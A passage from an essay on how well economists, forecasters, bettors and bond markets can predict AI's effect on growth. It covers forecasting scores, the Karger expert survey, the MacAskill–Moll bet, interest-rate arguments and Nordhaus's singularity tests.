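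Whether that case is close enough to the future depends on which similarities matter, and Sugden admits that he can't settle such questions in general. Jones and Tonetti put the share of tasks that machines do at 81 percent for 2023, so by that measure today's economy is already close to a highly automated one. But no past economy comes close if it matters more whether machines can do research or run companies. Readers also differ in what they find credible. Many economists see nothing odd in a world where AI does almost everything and people still own all the capital, but Kulveit finds such a world hard to believe.

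In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik argues that economics advances mainly by adding models to its collection, and that economists need skill to choose the right one for each case. The choice depends on what he calls critical assumptions, those that would change the conclusion if the economist made them more realistic. Friedman also wanted better criteria for deciding which model to use for which problem.

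In Rodrik's view, the bottleneck model and the AK model, in which machines do all the work, need not conflict. The first suits an economy where some essential tasks still need people, and the second suits one where none do. An economist could justify using the bottleneck model for 2030 by showing that construction, nursing and repair work will still need people then. This approach is sensible for explaining past events, because the economist can check which assumptions held, but choosing a model for 2045 requires forecasting what machines will be able to do. The approach still improves the debate by replacing a dispute about growth with one about when machines will learn particular tasks, a question engineers can help answer.

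### Criticism without a forecast

Suppose a government puts a tax of $1 on something that sells a million units a year, and expects to raise $1 million. An economist can point out that people will probably buy less of it at the higher price, without knowing how much less. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, use a tax example like this to show that economic theory can be valuable even when it yields no forecast. They separate two uses of a theory:

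- A theory *predicts* an outcome if the outcome follows in every plausible way of modelling the situation.
- A theory *critiques* an argument if the argument works in only some of those ways, or in none.

By these definitions, growth theory does not predict a cap on growth, because the cap appears in some plausible models and not in others. But it gives reasons to doubt two popular arguments. Output may not grow without limit even if AI soon does 95 percent of tasks, because the last 5 percent may be essential and have no substitutes. Growth also need not stay near 2 percent just because some tasks will always need people, since the cap may be far above today's output.

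The bottleneck model is probably most useful at present for criticizing other arguments. For that purpose it only has to be plausible, so nobody has to wait decades to find out whether it was right. However, people have to agree on which models are plausible, and those who think a single elasticity for all tasks is absurd won't be persuaded. A government deciding how much to borrow also needs to know more than which arguments are bad.

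A later paper by Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (2022), describes another use of models that involves no forecast. An architect's scale model of a town square may show an existing square or a proposed one, but it may also just test whether the buildings would fit. Proofs that explosive growth is compatible with standard growth theory are of this last kind. They show that the assumptions are consistent with each other, which is worth knowing, but they are not evidence that the assumptions will come true.

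Gilboa and colleagues add that economists can interpret the same theory differently depending on the context and on the argument they are making. This does no harm if they say which interpretation they mean, but otherwise they can slide from testing whether ideas fit together to giving practical advice, which is what Pfleiderer complained about.

### When fitting the past is not enough

Some philosophers are much less willing to excuse models from empirical tests. Alexander Rosenberg argued in the 1990s that a science should get better at predicting over time and that economics had not. He blamed the practice of explaining behaviour by people's beliefs and desires, which economists can't measure well enough to improve their predictions.

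Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott doubt that economic models even explain events unless they also succeed empirically. They studied the auctions of radio licences that the US government began in 1994, which many economists regard as a triumph of game theory. In their account, theory supplied useful ideas, but no model covered the auction the government ran. The designers got it to work through laboratory experiments and many adjustments specific to the case. If they are right, a design's success in a single case can justify trust in it without showing that the general theory behind it is true.

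Northcott, in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, works out when a theory needs to have predicted events and when it is enough for it to fit what people already know. After the dollar rises, analysts can credit interest rates, good manufacturing data, political trouble abroad or traders taking profits. All of these explanations fit, but few people predicted the rise. How far a piece of evidence E favours a hypothesis H over a rival H* depends on the ratio

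P(E if H is true) / P(E if H* is true)

Suppose the evidence is that US growth stayed near 2 percent a year while computers improved enormously. Bottlenecks would explain this, but so would the view that new ideas have become harder to find. If both views imply steady growth, the likelihood ratio is one, and a person who thought them equally likely should still think so. Now suppose the two views lead to different predictions about how spending will shift over the next three years. If the actual shift had an 80 percent chance under the bottleneck view and a 20 percent chance under the other, the ratio would be four, and the same person should then be 80 percent confident in the bottleneck view.

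Northcott allows four exceptions, in which fitting known facts is enough:

1. No plausible rival exists. Germany's rapid expansion of its money supply explains its hyperinflation of 1923, and nobody has a good alternative.
2. Everyone accepts the theory and only a number is missing. Astronomers can work out the mass of a new moon of Jupiter from the movements of nearby objects.
3. Further evidence about the past separates the rivals. If restaurant wages fell in one town, it may turn out that a generous owner had retired and the new one paid less.
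4. A controlled experiment has ruled out the rivals.

The bottleneck claim has rivals, so the first exception does not apply. The second applies to much of the work on AI and growth, where economists set the numbers in a model so that it reproduces the past. But setting a theory's numbers this way does not support that theory over others. Jones and Tonetti's results show how strong the bottlenecks must have been if their model is right, but they are much weaker evidence that the model is right.

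The third exception is more promising. Detailed histories of individual industries could show whether output stalled at the steps that still needed people. Experiments could help too, but they might make bottlenecks look weaker than they are. If researchers gave AI to a random group of firms and it took over half of their tasks, those firms could hire more people from the rest of the economy to do the other half. A whole economy has no such outside supply of workers.

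Northcott also thinks economists give models too much credit for fitting past data because they take only certain rivals seriously. Friedman and Anna Schwartz explained in 1963 why changes in the money supply affect incomes. In 2000, Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer offered a different explanation that fitted the main data equally well, without mentioning the earlier work. Northcott argues that economists preferred the newer explanation because its agents were fully rational and its mathematics was formal. When economists consider so few rivals, a model that fits the data can seem to be the best explanation. Northcott therefore concludes that anyone who does not accept this restriction on rivals should usually insist on predictions.

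### Economies that do not exist yet

*Sci-fi economics* makes the opposite complaint, that economists spend too much effort on the past. Journals reward studies of past events, but anyone who uses these studies to make decisions has to assume that the future will be similar. Its example is a well-known study of call-centre workers who received an early AI assistant, in which the less skilled workers gained most. By 2024, AI models were far better than the one in the study, and the essay argues that AI would more often replace customer service workers than assist them. A careful measurement of the past can therefore be a worse guide to the next decade than an openly speculative model.

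The essay calls for economists to model policies in economies that nobody has seen. Its first example is a government that wants more people to drive electric cars and can pay buyers, build charging stations or subsidise manufacturers. To choose between these, the government needs some picture of a market that does not exist yet. The essay's main AI example is Acemoglu's forecast. It rejects his model and conclusions but praises the paper because critics can dispute its written assumptions and anyone can later compare its forecast with what happened.

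These two benefits arrive at different times. Critics could examine the assumptions immediately, as Gilboa and colleagues would hope. The estimate covers ten years from 2024, so for most of that time it does little to meet Northcott's demand for successful predictions. A cap on growth is even harder to test, because it might not take effect until the 2040s or later.

Economists could narrow that gap by using the same models to predict earlier outcomes. Those who expect strong bottlenecks and those who expect weak ones could each publish dated forecasts of spending on the tasks that AI makes cheap and of pay in the jobs it can't do.

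## The case for forecasting by judgement, bets and market prices

People can publish dated forecasts without a model. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades asking people for the probability of political and economic events and scoring their answers against what happened. His work is one answer to Knight's doubt that anyone can give well-founded odds for an event without precedents, because forecasters can be judged on their record across many events, even if each event is unique. If someone has given 200 unrelated events a 10 percent chance each, and about 20 of them happened, their next 10 percent forecast deserves some trust. How much depends on whether skill at forecasting wars or elections carries over to AI and growth.

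### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying 90 percent.

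Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. They also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock once asked whether various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 25 years, and the answer was yes for 12 percent of the questions. Someone who had said 12 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have given Pakistan the same chance as Sweden.

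Forecasts can also be scored only if the questions are precise. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to assess. The economists' statement of July 2026 has the same problem because it uses "may" and "could".

Scores make it possible to find the best forecasters. In a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock and others called the most accurate 2 percent each year "superforecasters", and these forecasters stayed accurate in later years. Averaging many people's forecasts also helps, because some of their mistakes cancel out.

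### How skill fades with distance

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, explains that the specialists in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) predicted better than chance, despite the book's reputation for proving that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The specialists struggled to beat educated outsiders and, for economic indicators, simple extrapolation. Their accuracy fell as the events got further away. The book's main study covered at most five years, so it couldn't show whether anyone can forecast further ahead.

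In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked a few people about events 10 and 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score all the answers. Some questions were about nuclear weapons and others about changes to national borders.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
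| Increase in score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

A forecaster who knew in advance how often change would occur, and gave that probability every time, would have scored about 0.08 on weapons and 0.13 on borders. Both groups did better than this, so they had some skill at identifying the likely cases. Specialist knowledge helped with weapons but not with borders. Extending the forecasts from 5 to 25 years raised the score by about 0.04 on weapons and 0.10 on borders, which removed much of the advantage over the constant forecast.

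This is real evidence of long-range skill, but it comes from only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of being right, and 65 percent of the answers were zero. A sudden acceleration in growth is much harder to forecast.

Their study also describes how people tend to underestimate how fast yearly risks add up over long horizons, and may give nearly the same probability for ten years as for 25. If an event has a constant chance p of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. A 5 percent yearly chance of a structural break in growth therefore becomes 40 percent over ten years and 72 percent over 25.

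### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions to be resolved. Four of them concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

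| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Both also greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so simple pessimism about technology does not explain their errors on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

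Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. For AI and growth, however, extending different trends supports different forecasts. The trend in AI's abilities suggests that machines will soon do most cognitive work, while the trend in US output suggests growth of about 2 percent. One of these trends may have to break, and we can't tell which by extending them.

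Accuracy on the short-range questions was also not associated with any particular view of the long-range risks. A good record over three years is therefore weak evidence about whose forecast for 2050 to trust.

AI systems may soon do some of this forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 entries rank above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard of a forecasting benchmark. Cheap and accurate forecasts would be useful for questions that resolve within months. But AI systems, like people, have no experience of an economy transformed by AI.

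### What economists and forecasters expect

Tetlock also co-wrote the largest survey on AI and the US economy. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 69 economists and 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes took part. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

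- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress a higher chance, 45 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

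| | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' often-quoted forecast of 3.5 percent growth under rapid progress is for the late 2040s. They were very unsure of it, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. Even so, no group's median forecast was close to explosive growth. In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade conflicts to hold growth back.

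The economists' all-things-considered forecast is about half a percentage point above most official projections for the late 2020s and about a point above them for the late 2040s, which suggests that they expect more from AI in the later period. The gap widens because their forecast is the same for both periods, while the official projections that Karger and colleagues compare it with fall from about 2 percent to between 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

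They expected larger changes in employment and in how income and wealth are divided. Under rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs. The labour share of income would fall from 55 to 45 percent. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent. Karger and colleagues note that wealth in the United States was last that concentrated in 1939.

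The groups differed more over policy than over growth. The economists' favourite policy was retraining for displaced workers, which 72 percent supported. Only 14 percent of them supported guaranteed government jobs, compared with 57 percent of the public. The groups' growth forecasts were too similar to explain a gap that large, so it probably comes from different values or different views of what governments do well.

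### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people disagree much more about AI's future abilities than about economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues combined their economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–29 into one distribution, then divided its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
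| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists linked to the scenarios | 0.3% |

About 5 percent of the spread lies between scenarios. Most of the spread is each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement among economists makes up only 16.4 percent of the total, and about a fiftieth of that disagreement is linked to the scenarios.

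The scenarios matter so little because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If an event with probability p would change growth by d percentage points, uncertainty about it adds p × (1 − p) × d² to the variance. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so it adds 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, which is roughly 5 percent of the total variance of about 2.2. Had they expected rapid progress to add 12 points, the same 14 percent chance would have added about 17 to the variance, far more than everything else combined.

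The 5 percent therefore mostly reflects the economists' belief that rapid progress would add only about a point. It is good evidence of what they think, but not evidence that AI's abilities will matter little.

The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only under rapid progress and for the all-things-considered forecasts, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Disagreement over which of those two will happen therefore falls within that scenario. This probably makes little difference, since the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart. Two economists may also mean different things by rapid progress, with one imagining AI that barely meets the description and the other imagining AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues concede this but think, based on the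 written explanations, that the effect is small.

Their cap on extreme forecasts matters more for the question of explosive growth. They limited growth to 10 percent in the combined distributions so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the results. Someone expecting 30 percent would therefore appear to disagree with the median much less than they actually do. Cunningham's conclusion could still be right for the published forecasts, which include Epoch AI's 30 percent, even if it is wrong for these 69 economists.

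One of the superforecasters who took part was shocked by the results. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), this participant gives rapid progress a 49 percent chance and predicts US growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large. The post suspects that many forecasts in the survey are too low by a factor of about ten, and gives several reasons:

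- Participants relied too much on past growth rates.
- The AI company employees who were willing to spend hours on a survey may have been those who saw the least effect from AI. Only 30 took part, from a list of about 2,200.
- For forecasts more than ten years ahead, AI's abilities can't be separated from how fast firms adopt it, because capable AI could start new companies staffed mostly by AI.

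The adoption point is the best of these. The economists' comparison with electricity assumes that existing firms have to reorganise, but competition from new firms could considerably shorten the delay this causes. Karger and colleagues also admit that participants may have relied too much on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently next to each question. The suspicion about who took part is less convincing, because superforecasters and members of the public had no AI job to keep them away, and their forecasts were just as far from 32 percent.

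### Bets on explosive growth

Karger and colleagues gave prizes for well-argued explanations, so no money depended on whether their participants were right. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll, who thinks even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely in that time, staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Andrew Ho staked another $200,000 against the other two.

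If p is the probability of such growth, the two sides break even when

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

which gives p = 20 percent. MacAskill's side should accept these odds if they think the chance is higher, and Moll's side if they think it is lower. The bet reveals little more than that, because Moll would win the same amount whether he believed 1 percent or 19 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but sees a genuine disagreement.

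The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* rule out some misleading ways to win. Output per person must be 15 percent above its highest level as of a year earlier. If it fell from 100 to 88 in a recession and then rose to 103, the 17 percent growth would not count, because 103 is only 3 percent above the old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would come very close to the threshold, with GDP growing by 15.4 percent in its final year, or about 14.8 percent per person if the population grows by 0.5 percent.

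The break-even of 20 percent assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner after an explosion as without one. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but that doesn't help if everyone is much richer and an extra $10,000 hardly matters. If a dollar after an explosion is worth only a fraction v of a dollar otherwise, the break-even probability becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

That is 33 percent if v is one half and 50 percent if v is a quarter. Someone who put the chance of explosive growth at 30 percent could then sensibly take Moll's side.

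A single year of 15 percent growth wouldn't reduce the value of money that much. If a dollar loses value in proportion to how rich people are, v is about 0.87 and the break-even is 22 percent. The effect is large only for people who expect to become several times richer soon afterwards. For someone who expects to lose their job to AI, money would be worth more after an explosion, and the break-even would fall below 20 percent. MacAskill's winnings would go to charities working on AI safety and similar risks, so their value to him depends on how much good those charities could still do at that point, and nobody could collect winnings if AI had killed everyone.

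Earlier bets tried to deal with this problem. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023), the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, that world output would not exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 against $500, which again gives a break-even probability of 20 percent for such growth. Because $2,000 would be trivial after explosive growth, they set the stakes as the future value of those sums invested in large US companies. This works well if share prices rise with the economy, but they might not.

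### What interest rates imply

Investors stake far more money on the future than the people making these bets do. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to judge whether investors expect transformative AI. They consider share prices a poor guide because the profits might go to companies whose shares aren't publicly traded, or governments might seize them. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

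Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years would like to spend some of that money now, and so saves less or borrows more. If everyone does this, interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and σ is their willingness to let it vary over time. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

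Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who may not be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save. Studies of individuals support this. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

*AGI and the EMH* (2023) first made this argument, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. It concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

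But the jump from 2 to 31 percent assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that growth will average 15 percent over the next ten years and otherwise expect 1 percent. With the same ρ and σ, the ten-year rate rises only from 2.0 to 3.6 percent, because investors also value a bond for the 80 percent of cases in which they don't get rich. With a 5 percent chance, the rate is 2.4 percent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are consistent with investors seeing a small chance of it.

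Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates rise by about half a percentage point on average when expected growth rises by one point. But many other things move rates by that much, and expected growth accounted for only 1 to 27 percent of the variation in rates, depending on the data and method.

The argument also depends on extra consumption being worth less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings treatments for ageing rather than a third car, people may want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and that rates would not rise if people cared only about their consumption relative to others', or if investors failed to see the change coming. Greater uncertainty about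 growth would lower rates, since people save more when they might end up poorer.

A more serious objection is that the people who buy safe bonds may not share in the growth. Suppose the economy grows by 11 percent a year, but AI takes over so much work that bondholders expect their own consumption to fall by 1 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, the Ramsey rule then gives a real rate of zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model similarly has the safe interest rate falling to near zero as growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), a race to accumulate wealth pushes rates up well before any breakthrough. If one economist can get both results from reasonable-looking assumptions, low rates are much weaker evidence of what investors expect from AI than they first seemed.

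*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields change around the release of major AI models. Its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, good news about AI should raise yields instead.

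Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that investors became more pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that a typical release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points. They also list explanations in which investors expect faster growth. Wealth may shift to people who save more, as in some models of inequality, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

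Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summarised the first version of the paper with a "No" to the title question. The 2026 version concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but the interpretation of what it implies about investors' beliefs changed.

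The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by 3 percentage points in three years, but the ten-year yield was between 3.5 and 4.5 percent at both the start and the end of the period. Either the effect faded or other news cancelled it out. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Björkegren in which yields fall when companies release models they keep under their own control, but rise when they release models that anyone can download and run. That pattern would make sense if investors care about who will own the gains from AI as well as their size.

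## How past forecasts fared, and what present data can decide

Bets and bond prices show what people expect from AI, but not whether they are right. Official forecasters have published growth forecasts for decades and compared them with actual growth, so their record is the best evidence of how far ahead anyone can predict it.

### The record of official forecasts

CBO (2023) compared its five-year forecasts of US growth since the late 1970s with the outcomes. The typical miss was 0.8 percentage points a year, or 1.1 points by a measure that gives more weight to large errors. The average forecast from about 50 private forecasters was about as accurate, and the White House's forecasts were slightly less accurate. CBO uses its past errors to estimate its present uncertainty. In early 2023 it forecast growth of 1.9 percent a year over five years, with a two-thirds chance that growth would fall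 between 0.6 and 3.1 percent.

Most of the dispute about AI falls within that range. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel forecast 0.68, so the gap between them is smaller than CBO's typical error. If growth over the next five years beat CBO's forecast by half a point, we couldn't tell from that alone whether AI was the reason. But growth of 15 percent in a year would exceed the forecast by far more than CBO's typical error.

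Some of CBO's largest errors came from changes in the average growth of labour productivity:

| Period | Average growth of US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8% a year |
| 1974–1996 | about 1.5% a year |
| 1997–2005 | more than 3% a year |
| 2006–2022 | 1.4% a year |

After 1974, most forecasters expected productivity growth to return to its old rate, and their forecasts were too high. After 1997, their forecasts were too low for several years. CBO says the causes of such shifts are easy to identify only several years later. The 1997 shift is the closest precedent for a boost from AI, because it came largely from information technology and heavy investment in it. Economists did not predict that acceleration, even though they had watched firms buy computers for decades.

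In Britain, official forecasts of productivity growth were mostly too high. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's forecasts since 2010, kept expecting productivity growth to recover from the 2008 financial crisis. Output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year in the decade before the crisis, but by only 0.5 percent a year in the decade after it (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025, *Trend setters*). Ten years at the lower rate leave output per hour 15 percent below the old path. The old path is therefore 18 percent higher, which matches the gain in Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's example of AI spreading through knowledge work. So official forecasters can miss a change as large as the one many economists hope for from AI.

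In its *Forecast evaluation report 2017* (2017), the OBR explains why it was optimistic. At first, firms seemed to be keeping workers they didn't need, and later the damaged banks seemed to be slowing the movement of money and people to better uses. Both problems faded, but productivity did not recover. In March 2017 the OBR still assumed that trend productivity growth would reach 1.8 percent by 2021, although actual growth had averaged 0.2 percent over the previous five years. It has since lowered its assumption several times. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that, after the cut of November 2025, the OBR expects trend growth to rise from 0.7 percent in 2026 to only 1.0 percent in 2030.

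*The Missing Link*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, blames the forecast errors on the habit of expecting growth to return to its average, and argues that forecasters should have analysed what was driving productivity. This criticism is only partly fair, because the OBR did have plausible explanations, which turned out to be wrong or incomplete. An economist who explains in detail why AI will raise growth could be wrong in the same way.

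Errors can also cancel out, making a forecast look better than it was. British employment and working hours exceeded the OBR's forecasts while productivity fell short, so its GDP forecasts were closer than its productivity forecasts. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) gives a more extreme case. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, the OBR published three scenarios. The central one put government borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion, and it was actually £152 billion. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario, and tax and other receipts were £180 billion higher. None of the scenarios allowed for the surge in inflation that followed. An AI scenario could likewise come close on GDP while being badly wrong about wages, investment and jobs.

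More detailed models do not necessarily forecast growth better. *Economic World Model* (2026) compares a new model with an older one on US data for 2020 to 2024. The new model came closer to the actual level of output, but its typical error for annual output growth was 2.71 points, compared with 2.66 for the older model. The test covered only five years, and the pandemic made them hard to forecast.

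### How uncertain long-run growth is without AI

Forecast errors over five years are a poor guide to growth over fifty, and a century of data contains only two separate fifty-year periods. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson developed a method for this problem. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) explains that they extract the slow movements from a series and ignore the yearly ups and downs. They then allow for several ways the average might drift and build a range that should remain reliable under all of them. Müller, James Stock and Watson later modelled 113 countries together, with data from 1900 to 2017. Pooling the countries narrowed the ranges, but the forecasts for the next hundred years remained very uncertain.

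In 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared a statistical forecast of this kind with a survey of experts. Their main estimate was that world output per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 90 percent chance that growth will average between 0.3 and 3.9 percent a year. The average person in 2100 would be 1.3 times as rich as in 2010 at the bottom of that range, and about 31 times as rich at the top.

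A forecaster of AI's long-run effects should admit to at least roughly this much uncertainty, because AI adds to the other reasons why growth might change. But the same bell curve cannot be used to estimate the chance of explosive growth, because it rests mostly on a century in which world growth never came near 10 percent and no machine could do most human work. On that curve, average growth of 10 percent would be seven standard deviations above the centre, which makes it practically impossible.

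### Predictions about automation that have come due

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People usually, and fairly, cite this failed forecast as a warning against believing AI researchers about timing.

In the same essay, Simon predicted that people would stay employed, doing the work in which their comparative advantage was greatest, such as manual jobs in messy surroundings and services that depend on meeting the customer. People did stay employed, and many of them do work of this kind. This doesn't confirm Simon's economics, though, because his forecast was conditional on machines that never arrived.

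In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. Over the next ten years, US employment grew by about 20 million. The number of telemarketers, whose estimated risk was 99 percent, fell by more than half, but the number of accountants and auditors, at 94 percent, rose.

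Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear, and two decades have not yet passed. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD used a related measure of risk to study 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, and found that employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The measure helped predict which jobs would grow slowly, but it would have been wrong as a forecast of mass unemployment.

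Today's task-based forecasts also start from ratings of what AI could do, and that result suggests such ratings are better at ranking occupations than at predicting totals. It doesn't show that the totals will be small this time. Much of the software of the 2010s followed fixed rules or recognised narrow patterns, and a firm that wanted to automate an accountant's job had to break it into pieces first. Modern AI systems can take on many of those pieces without a separate program for each.

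### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Instead of waiting for a forecast to come due, an economist can ask whether the economy already shows early signs of explosive growth. Nordhaus did this in a paper that first appeared in 2015 and that a journal published in 2021. In his model, growth explodes only if information and computing can replace other inputs easily enough. If they can, several trends should appear well before the explosion, and he turned these into seven tests:

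1. People spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, such as information goods.
2. Productivity growth speeds up.
3. Capital's share of income rises.
4. The amount of capital per unit of output rises faster and faster.
5. The prices of capital goods fall faster and faster.
6. Computers, software and similar equipment make up a growing share of all capital.
7. Wages grow faster and faster.

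US data passed only the third and sixth tests. Even in those two, the trends were so slow that extending them put the singularity about a century away.

Newer data have weakened one of these two results and strengthened the other. CBO reported in 2023 that workers' share of income, which fell in the early 2000s, had partly recovered over the previous ten years, so the rise in capital's share now looks less like a steady trend. The boom in data centres has strengthened the result of the sixth test. Productivity grew 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2022, clearly failing the second test.

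The tests are good at ruling out a growth explosion that is already under way, but they give little warning of one that starts quickly. AI was doing only about 1.4 percent of US work in mid-2026, so capital's share of income would hardly have moved even if the economy were on the path to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The seventh test also depends on the model, because wages soar as growth explodes in Nordhaus's model, while in the extreme scenario office workers' wages fall below what they would have been without AI even as growth reaches 15 percent.

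### What current productivity figures can show

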